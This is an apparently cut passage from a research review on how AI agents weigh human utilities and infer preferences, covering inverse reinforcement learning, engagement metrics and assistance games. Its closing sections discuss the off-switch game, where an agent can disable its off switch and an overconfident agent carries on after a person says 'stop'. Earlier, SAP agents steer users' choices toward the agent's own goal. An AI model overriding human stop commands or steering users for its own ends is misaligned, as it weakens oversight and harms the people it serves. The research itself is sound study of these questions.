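As ρ approaches 1, the rule sends β towards 0. This is harmless when the two utilities are identical, because every β then gives the same objective. But two utilities can rise and fall together without being identical. When Shapira and Azaria tried β = 0 on the road, the agent moved down into the lower row and stayed there forever, because it was out of the person's way there and its own delay no longer counted. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent's score comes to about −1,000.

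Shared crash losses can produce a high correlation between parties who otherwise disagree completely. Suppose that a share c of the van's recorded meetings on the narrow road ended in a crash, at −100 each. The rest were split evenly between the van going first, at (30, 20), and the car going first, at (20, 30). The correlation is then

ρ = (125²c − 5²) ÷ (125²c + 5²)

The 125 is the gap between the score for a crash and the average safe score, and the 5 is how much each safe score differs from that average depending on who goes first.

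| Meetings that end in a crash | Correlation ρ | Own-weight β |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 10 percent | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The two parties want the same things in every row of the table, but β falls from 1 to almost 0 as the recorded driving gets worse. Crashes probably caused much of the correlation in Shapira and Azaria's games too. Two of the four agents used to collect data averaged about −60 points, so they must have crashed very often. Recordings with better drivers could have produced a quite different β.

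The rule also doesn't account for units. Doubling all of the person's points doesn't change the correlation, so β stays the same, but the person's score counts for twice as much in the plan.

The 2022 paper replaced the rule with one that takes account of the behaviour model's accuracy, μ, for a single step. Let H be the agent's best achievable score and L a low one. Shapira and Azaria assume that:

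1. Any effort the agent makes for the person succeeds fully, and takes the agent's own score a fraction ρ of the way from L to H.
2. Any effort the agent makes for itself succeeds in proportion to the model's accuracy.
3. Accuracy falls as the agent becomes more selfish, from μ near β = 0 to μ/2 at β = 1.

The fraction of the way from L to H that the agent gets is then

g(β) = β(1 − β/2)μ + (1 − β)ρ

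Its slope is μ(1 − β) − ρ, which is zero at β = 1 − ρ/μ. This is the new rule, and it gave 0.13 again for the road.

With ρ at 0.74, that result requires an accuracy of about 0.85. Putting these numbers into the formula gives g = 0.747 at β = 0.13 and 0.740 at β = 0. By the formula, an agent that ignored its own score completely would lose almost nothing, but the real one never finished. The first assumption fails because a person can cross the road while the agent stays in the lower row, so serving the person doesn't get the agent across.

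The third assumption is also doubtful. Even if the model predicted every step correctly, the formula would set β to 0.26, although an agent with a perfect model would earn the most by aiming for its own score. The experiment is good evidence that one planner with a low β did well in one game, but much weaker evidence for either rule.

Both rules also need the person's utility, which Shapira and Azaria took from the game's scoring. They would have to learn a real driver's utility, which they suggest inferring from behaviour.

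### A game in which one player can do all the work

The 2022 paper added a cleaning game, which 412 people played on three maps. Two players start with 50 points each on a grid with five pieces of dirt. They lose 5 points for each step they take and 1 for standing still. When the last piece is gone, both players get 100 points, whoever did the cleaning, so each would like the other to do it.

The behaviour model was a neural network that predicted between 81 and 87 percent of people's moves. The agents that used it learned by trial and error in simulation. The second rule gave own-weights of 0.42, 0.74 and 0.62 on the three maps. The average scores here are in hundreds of points:

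| Agent | Agent's score | People's score | Times people stood still per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| learned, β = 1 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| learned, β from the rule | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| cleans by the shortest route | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2.6 |

The selfish learner did no better than an agent that did nothing. The weighted agent earned about 9 points more than the selfish learner, and its human partners earned 53 more. People were also far more willing to keep working, which fits the idea that they respond to how an agent treats them. But they scored highest with the agent that just cleaned, and they rated it much more collaborative than the weighted agent (5.26 against 3.76).

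### Advice that people can ignore

People on the road couldn't avoid dealing with the agent, but they can more easily ignore one that only gives advice. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Gal and colleagues (2016) built the Social agent for Advice Provision (SAP) for cases in which the agent and the person have different goals.

In their first task, a person chose one of four routes to work each day for about 25 days. The person's pay depended on short travel times, while the agent aimed to save fuel. The quickest route took 52 minutes on average and used 8 litres, and the most economical took 72 minutes and used 4. Only the agent had information about the day's traffic. It recommended a route, which the person could take or ignore. The person knew the agent's goal differed from their own.

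SAP recommended the route with the lowest value of

β × (fuel ÷ average fuel) + (1 − β) × (time ÷ average time)

Azaria and colleagues used simulation instead of a formula to choose β. They fitted several models to recorded choices. In the best-fitting model, people remember the results of taking each route and of following the advice, and give more weight to recent days. They usually choose what has worked best. The researchers simulated 10,000 such people for each β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the value that led to the least fuel use, 0.58.

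| Advice | β | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| best for the person | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| best for the agent | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| SAP | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

People took the selfish advice 31 percent of the time, slightly more than the 25 percent expected if they had chosen among the four routes at random. SAP did better because it sometimes recommended a route that used more fuel than necessary. One day it recommended a route that used 4.19 litres and took 18 minutes over one that would have used 3 litres and taken 43 minutes, and the person accepted. The next day it recommended a route that used only 1.6 litres but took 31 minutes, and the person accepted that too.

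SAP chose its advice without considering what had happened before, so this was not a deliberate investment in trust, although it looks like one. With the average route at 5.6 litres and 68 minutes, the formula gives the first day's economical route 0.58 and the quick one 0.55, so SAP would have recommended the quick one to anybody.

In the second task, 272 people set a car's climate control to a power level from 1 to 10, and the agent's goal was a low level. The selfish advice was always level 1, and people followed it only 19.5 percent of the time. It still lowered the average level from 5.20 without advice to 4.44, because people could choose a lower level without going all the way down to 1. SAP lowered the average to 3.95.

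In both tasks, SAP was the best agent at achieving its own goal, but people did no better with it than with no advice. Their journeys took 64.8 minutes with SAP and 64.0 without advice. With the climate control, they scored 11.02 with SAP, 11.26 with the selfish agent and 12.29 without advice. SAP gave some weight to people's comfort and the selfish agent gave it none, but people ended up less comfortable with SAP because they followed its advice more.

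An earlier paper with the same title, by Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2012), tested SAP on new people and new road conditions. It compared two versions of SAP whose β came from different models of the person. In one set of conditions, the version with β = 0.66 used 5 percent less fuel than the one with β = 0.33, and people's journeys took 11 percent longer.

SAP also did better than agents that planned their advice over the whole series of days. Azaria and colleagues suggest that those planners relied too heavily on an imperfect model of the person. In the climate task the planner also had to use a simplified model, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But SAP's predictions show no sign of overestimation, since it used 5.52 litres in simulation and 5.08 with people. Choosing among 101 values of β leaves much less room for exploiting a model's errors than choosing among all possible policies.

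### How people judge an agent that shares

If people can choose whether to interact with an agent, it also has to be one they want to interact with. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this with 501 people and a game called Coins. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player is always better off taking the nearest coin, but both do best if they each take only coins of their own colour.

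The researchers trained selfish agents and prosocial ones. The prosocial agents had an extra incentive to keep the two players' rewards equal, which counts the other party's outcome differently than a fixed β does. They learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each type of agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones.

In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents, rated them and said which they preferred. They saw the prosocial agents as much warmer and liked them more. Perceptions of warmth and competence predicted these preferences better than people's own scores did. Oddly, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, and they liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilful one, perhaps partly because it took fewer coins.

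Saying that one likes an agent has no consequences, so in the third study 301 people each played with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Those who found the agent warmer were more likely to choose to play with it again. The ratings again predicted the choice better than the score did, with values of 0.24 and 0.10 on a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1.

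People can also take advantage of an agent's generosity. Some took coins from the prosocial agents because it was easy, and a few wrote that they felt guilty. Others held back for the same reason. The experiment lasted minutes, so it doesn't show which response would be more common if people met a household robot or a van every day.

### Noise, several models and taking turns

Azaria lists other remedies that designers could use instead of weighting or alongside it, such as adding noise to the model of the person. Suppose the van's model predicts that 5 percent of drivers will drive on. Its designers mix in a 25 percent chance that the driver picks an action at random, which raises the estimate to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 16 percent. That is above one in seven, so the van waits. If the original 5 percent was right, the van loses an average of 13 points per meeting by waiting.

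A little noise in the model of the person doesn't always prevent overestimation. The counting formula in the road game gave every available action some probability, and the selfish planner still expected 20 points too many. SAP's model uses quantal response, which makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Neither kind of noise represents people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

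Another remedy is to fit several models, using different data or different starting points for the neural network, and see where they disagree. If three models estimate the chance that a driver keeps going at 2, 5 and 20 percent, a van that plans for the most pessimistic estimate waits, while a van that plans for the 9 percent average drives on. Azaria suggests using the average or the median when the agent's and the person's interests mostly coincide. In the road game, a second model would have exposed the overestimated plan, which had a predicted score of 13.63 points under one model and 0.51 under the other. But models fitted to the same recordings can make the same errors, in which case their agreement is little evidence that their predictions are right.

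Azaria also proposes that the agent sometimes serve its own utility and sometimes the person's, and signal which it is doing. On the narrow road, this would let the van and the car share going first, which weighting alone does not. With β below one half, the van prefers to let the car go first in every meeting, and above one half it always prefers to go first itself. At exactly one half, the two outcomes tie at 25, and the van has no reason to choose either. If the van and a regular driver take turns instead, each averages 25 and both know whose turn it is. Azaria expects people to understand this arrangement and cooperate when the agent's turn comes, but gives no experiment to support this. Taking turns would also be hard among strangers who meet only once.

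### Weight for the agent's sake and for the person's

Azaria and colleagues call the user's satisfaction "a means to an end", and the same is true of the person's score in the road game. In both cases, the agent gives the person's outcome only as much weight as seems to help its own score. SAP's designers expect its β to fall in longer relationships, where bad advice would hurt the agent's own score more. By the same logic, β would rise if people had no alternative to the agent or couldn't tell good advice from bad.

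An agent can also give weight to a person's outcome as an end in itself. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds the expected future rewards of others in the environment to the agent's own reward. Designers can set how much these rewards count, and in simple grid worlds the agents' behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless.

The two kinds of agent can use the same formula, βu(A) + (1 − β)u(H), and differ only in how their designers choose β. SAP's designers searched for the value that saved the most fuel or energy. If they had searched for the lowest fuel use that didn't make people's journeys longer than they were without advice, they would have rejected the value they chose, given SAP's 64.8 minutes. Azaria and colleagues mention the similar option of making the user's satisfaction part of the agent's own utility.

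## Inferring what people want from what they do

Shapira and Azaria's agent could give weight to people's outcomes in the road game because the rules specified what each outcome was worth to them. Outside a game, an agent has to find this out, which it can do by watching what people do and working backwards to the utility function that best explains their behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a utility function to behaviour.

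*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two uses that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had in mind when they set out the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000. A utility function might help explain how people and animals learn, and a machine could use it to learn the same task. A utility function is also often much shorter than a full description of the behaviour. For example, "wants to reach the other side without being hit" describes a pedestrian briefly, and it also applies to roads that nobody has recorded.

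A machine that only has to copy a skill can use any utility function that produces good behaviour, but an agent meant to serve people's goals needs one that represents those goals accurately. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two aims and examine how far the usual methods can be trusted to infer people's goals.

### The noisy-rational model

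To get from actions to goals, an agent needs an assumption about how people choose. It could assume that they always take the best action, but then one slip would rule out a person's true goal, since nobody with that goal would have acted that way. Most researchers instead use a form of quantal response, the noisy-rational (or Boltzmann) model:

P(a) = exp(λ × Q(a)) ÷ Σ exp(λ × Q(b))

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including whatever it leads to later, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter λ describes how reliably the person picks better actions. When λ is 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best action.

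Suppose a pedestrian stands at a kerb beside a bus stop, and an approaching car's software has to judge whether they want to cross or are waiting for a bus. One in five people at this kerb crosses. Each second, the pedestrian steps either towards the road or away from it. Someone who wants to cross values a step towards the road 1 point more than a step away, and someone waiting for a bus values it 1 point less. With λ at 1, both kinds of people take the action they value more 73 percent of the time.

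After each step, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

new odds of crossing = old odds × P(step | wants to cross) ÷ P(step | waiting for a bus)

The odds start at 1 to 4. A step towards the road multiplies them by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which raises the probability of crossing from 20 to 40 percent. If the agent assumes a different λ, the same steps lead to different conclusions:

| What the pedestrian does | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 (correct) | λ = 3 |
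|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| one step towards the road | 25% | 40% | 83% |
| two steps towards the road | 31% | 65% | 99% |
| two steps away from it | 12% | 3.3% | 0.06% |

The last row is the dangerous one. A car that slows down whenever it estimates the chance of crossing at above 1 percent would slow for this pedestrian if it used the correct λ. With λ at 3, it would treat two careless steps as near proof that the pedestrian was waiting for a bus and keep its speed. With λ at 0.3, it would slow down more often than necessary, but further evidence could still change its estimate.

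In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) also found that overestimating λ did more harm than underestimating it in simulated navigation tasks. When a person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives that choice under the person's true utility function falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true utility function fits best whatever λ the agent assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure λ to guess low.

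More data makes a wrong λ less harmful. Someone who wants to cross will step towards the road 73 percent of the time, so an agent with any positive λ will eventually conclude that they want to cross. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, given unlimited data and an otherwise correct model, an agent with the wrong λ still learns how the person would rank every policy.

The agent does not learn how much the person cares. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong λ has the same effect as rescaling the person's utilities. A pedestrian who cares a lot but chooses carelessly (λ of 1, with 3 points at stake) behaves exactly like one who cares less but chooses carefully (λ of 3, with 1 point at stake). The difference matters when an agent has to weigh the pedestrian's wish to cross against its own delay.

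### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

The kerb example assumed that people tend to do what is good for them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an agent could learn without that assumption. They explain a person's behaviour using a utility function R and a planner, which is a rule that turns any utility function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The agent sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both R and the planner from it.

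A pedestrian who always waits for the green signal may want to cross safely and be good at doing so. They may instead want to be run over and always choose the worst way to achieve that, which reverses both the utility function and the planner of the first explanation. Or they may want nothing and wait out of fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the pedestrian for longer, or on other roads, cannot show which is right. Yet an agent trying to help would do opposite things under the first two.

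Any utility function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs what the person does. So whatever the agent does to help, some compatible utility function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that it does not help to identify the right one. Reversing both parts of an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so the explanation in which the pedestrian wants to be run over is about as simple as the one in which the pedestrian wants to be safe. The habit explanation is close to the simplest possible, since every explanation has to reproduce the policy and this one contains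 little else. Another very simple explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than these because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. The reversed explanation is a problem even if they are wrong.

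### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People can infer one another's goals and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone cannot supply. An agent also needs some of these assumptions to infer what people want.

The noisy-rational model is one such assumption. With λ above 0, better actions are always more likely, so the agent rules out a pedestrian who seeks danger and fails to find it before it has seen any data. The model is too strict for people with systematic biases, so some researchers start from it and let the agent adjust the planner to fit the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an early attempt promising, though its creators concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

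A designer can also give people a known goal and watch how they pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues estimated λ this way, with four practice goals and five responses for each. In simulation, the estimates worked almost as well as the true values. They also helped when people had biases that the noisy-rational model doesn't describe, both in simulation and in a study with real users. The method assumes that people accept the practice goal and choose about as well when they pursue their own goals.

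*Human irrationality* (2021) found that some biases make a person's goals easier to infer, provided the agent knows which bias the person has.

Other assumptions limit what the person's goals can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the example of assuming that utility depends only on the situation, not on the action taken in it. A pedestrian would then care about being on the far side of the road but not about the walk there. Data from several environments can also help. If actions have sufficiently different effects in each, the inferred utility function will carry over to new environments even if the agent can't identify it completely. Both remedies still need a sound assumption about how the person chooses.

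Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, its code might show which calculation it had made, as long as the names in the code were accurate. If she is human, someone would first have to learn to read the equivalent in her brain.

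### How much damage a wrong model does

No model of how people choose is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. For any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues can construct an imaginary person who differs from the agent's model by as little as they like, but whose goals the agent gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the inferred utility function of more than half the largest possible. They change the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which are a tiny share of everything the person might do but are all the agent sees. They acknowledge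 that nobody is likely to meet such a person.

The encouraging result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as something becomes more valuable to people, they never switch away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not change to vanilla because chocolate has got better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred utility ≤ (2/k) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the model, averaged over the situations the person meets, and k measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves this limit. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

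Experiments by Hong and colleagues mostly fit the encouraging result. In small grid worlds, simulated people overrated their control over where they moved or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The agent's error about their goals grew no faster than the error in its model of their behaviour. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the agent had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed expert flying would be wrong about where they were heading. As the researchers blended more of the real human behaviour into the model, the inferred position steadily improved. This is reassuring, but the agent had to infer only a single number, the pad's position.

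Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and that this distance can be small even when the goals are opposite. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee have nearly the same numbers but rank the drinks in reverse. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that depends on how the two utility functions rank policies. By this measure, an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can leave the agent with a utility function almost unrelated to the true one, and so can a small error about what the person's actions lead to.

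People usually give later rewards less weight. Suppose the agent assumes that they discount by 1 percent a second, and that one possible utility function gives a pedestrian 990 points for stepping onto a traffic island and takes away 1,000 for stepping off it a second later. When the pedestrian steps on, the later loss counts as 990, so the two cancel. Under the agent's assumption, someone with this utility function would behave as if the island didn't matter, so the agent has no evidence against the function. But if people actually discount by 2 percent, the loss counts as only 980, and the same function makes each visit to the island worth 10 points. With larger numbers, the island could outweigh everything else the pedestrian cares about.

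An agent would make this mistake only if it considered some strange utility functions. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the true utility function is still among them. This seems to explain much of the disagreement. A slightly wrong model does little harm when the agent only has to locate a landing pad, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for an agent that has to learn everything a person cares about.

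Larger errors about how people choose are common and do more ordinary damage. *Human irrationality* describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to see. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one. Across the tests, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more harm than the biases did when the agent knew about them.

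### Engagement as evidence of what people want

Social media companies have used behaviour to infer what vast numbers of people want. Their ranking programs predict which posts a user will engage with and show those first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. If a company takes engagement as evidence that users want to see such posts, it is assuming that users are roughly rational.

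In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that only wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

Each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. An item is worth v on average to the forward-looking side, and the time it takes could have been spent on something else worth W. After each item there is a probability q that the user still has a use for more. Once they have had enough, they try to leave, but with probability p an item sets off an impulse to look at one more. On average, a visit then has this length and this value to the forward-looking side:

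items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part they could not stop. Users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them, and stay away if the total is negative. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the company would see this as it made its content harder to put down:

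| Impulse probability p | Items seen | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Use rises steadily as users get less out of it, until they suddenly quit. Use is highest at the setting where they get nothing from it. If the company had instead made its content interesting for longer, with no impulses, a visit of 14 items would have been worth 7 to the user instead of 1. The company cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made.

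Engagement isn't always misleading in this model. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, use and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also have to decide which of the user's preferences are the real ones, and they choose those of the forward-looking side. Many people would agree with that choice, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and click records could not establish it.

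### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement differs from stated wishes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

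The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the measure was higher for the tweets ranked by engagement.

| Measure | Difference from newest tweets |
|---|---|
| anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| the same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| reader's happiness | +0.12 |
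| wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| the same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the program had picked, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, the preference was reversed. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first, and anyone judging by time alone would have concluded that people preferred the engagement ranking.

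The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell a great deal, and the feed contained no more tweets from the reader's own side than before.

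Each feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a real feed built on stated wishes might look different. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covered a single moment, whereas over months a ranking program also influences whom people follow.

More recent studies have also found wide gaps between stated preferences and engagement rankings. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-based feed less than random feeds did. Unlike the feeds in Milli and colleagues' study, theirs contained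 about as much content from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed did. Asking people what they want therefore does not always narrow the political content they see.

### Asking people

Azaria doubts that inverse reinforcement learning fully resolves his criticism, because it still models people only from their actions. He therefore suggests surveying people and asking them about particular actions. He expects a utility function learned from both actions and explanations to be more accurate, but has not tested this.

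An explanation can let an agent learn something that would otherwise take many observations. If the pedestrian at the kerb says they stepped forward to see whether the bus was coming, the agent doesn't have to watch several more steps to work out why. Azaria suggests collecting explanations for actions chosen at random or by the person, or letting the agent learn which actions are worth asking about. A car's designers could interview some pedestrians beforehand, since the car can't question them while it is moving.

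How the agent asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted to see preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent. Those who filled in a structured form showed no significant preference for their feed. Azaria likewise thinks it would be hard to build an interface for stating a complete utility function.

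Narrow questions may work better. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied MovieLens, a site that recommends films. Members' own guesses of how they would rate a particular film predicted their later ratings better than all of the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. A summary of someone's earlier guesses did not work as well as asking about the film in question. But most members ignored requests for a guess, and those who felt surest were somewhat too optimistic. The later ratings are also self-reports, so the study shows that people can predict their own opinion of a film, but it is weaker evidence about whether watching it was a good use of their time.

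People also may not know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An agent that treats a person's first answer as their goal may therefore mistake an effect of its own question for what the person wants.

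Others know what they want but have a reason not to say. Azaria notes that people may want to keep their preferences private, or may misreport them to get better treatment. If the van on the narrow road gave way to every driver who claimed to be in a hurry, drivers with time to spare would soon claim it too. The van could compare a driver's claim with how fast their car had been travelling, but it would then need a model of how hurried people drive.

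## Helping a person while unsure of the goal

Watching people and asking them questions both leave some doubt about what they want. An agent that has to act anyway must decide when to help, when to find out more and when to leave the choice to the person. An assistance game treats all three as one decision problem.

### A shared goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by listing its parts:

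- a set of states s, which describe the world
- a set of actions h for the person and a separate set of actions a for the agent
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, h, a), which say how likely each next state is
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ) that both parties receive, where θ stands for what the person wants
- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ
- a discount factor γ from 0 to 1, which makes later rewards count for less

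Chance picks the starting state and θ. Both parties see the state, but only the person sees θ. At every step they both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest average of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)

The agent always aims to raise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. If it sees someone look for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

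When both parties know the reward, as the two cooks in Overcooked do, the agent only has to predict its partner and do its share. When θ is hidden, an action can also be worthwhile for what it reveals about θ. This gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, even though the reward has no term for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ points to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items while the agent watches. Then the agent makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. An agent that hadn't watched would make 50 of each and earn 50 points. An agent that sees the person make two staples should make 90 staples. Watching the person's choice raises the agent's average to about 67.8 points, almost exactly what it would earn if it knew θ.

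Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, because one of each is worth only 1. But the agent would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each, the agent would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 points to avoid misleading the agent. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An agent that assumes people always do what is best in the moment, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does, would misread someone trying to teach it. Teaching adds little in this example, less than 0.3 points on average over all values of θ.

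Finding the best policies is difficult because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. But its policy only needs to depend on the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the full history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information, which reduces the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

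### When it pays to ask first

Suppose a household agent is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the person would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 30 percent chance that the papers matter, in which case throwing them out loses 15 points. The agent can throw them out at once, do nothing, or tell the person its plan and let them stop it. Throwing the papers out at once earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points on average, and doing nothing earns 0. Telling the person first earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, if the person stops the agent exactly when the papers matter.

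This is a version of a game in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the person can switch the agent off but the agent can disable the switch. Write U for the value of the planned action to the person and π(U) for the probability that they allow it. The agent gains this much by leaving the decision to them:

gain = average of π(U) × U − max(average of U, 0)

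If the person is rational, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. The agent then has no reason to disable its off switch, and nobody has to program it to accept being switched off.

People do make mistakes, and then the gain depends on how sure the agent is. In this table, a person who errs does so equally often in both directions:

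| Agent's belief that the papers are rubbish | Throw out at once | Ask, no errors | Ask, 5% errors | Asking pays if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 39% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0% |

An agent that is 99 percent sure of what the person wants, and expects the person to err one time in twenty, doesn't ask. This is reasonable if that confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler a button to stop it.

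The calculation also shows why the agent's model of the person matters. Suppose its behaviour model predicts only that people stop it 30 percent of the time, whatever the papers are. Asking then earns 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 points, less than the 2.5 for going ahead. The agent treats "stop" as an interruption unrelated to the papers, like a power cut. It has a reason to ask only if its model connects what people do with what is good for them. This supports Azaria's view that leaving out goals has a drawback, although a behaviour model that included the importance of the papers as an input could make the same connection.

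### Confident and wrong

The agent bases its calculation on its own beliefs, which may be false. Suppose the papers are tax records and the agent is wrongly 99 percent sure that they are rubbish. If the person shouts "stop", the agent's confidence falls only to a little over 80 percent, because it thinks the shout is probably a mistake. It still expects going ahead to be worth about 6 points, so it carries on. An agent that started out 70 percent sure would drop to 11 percent and stop.

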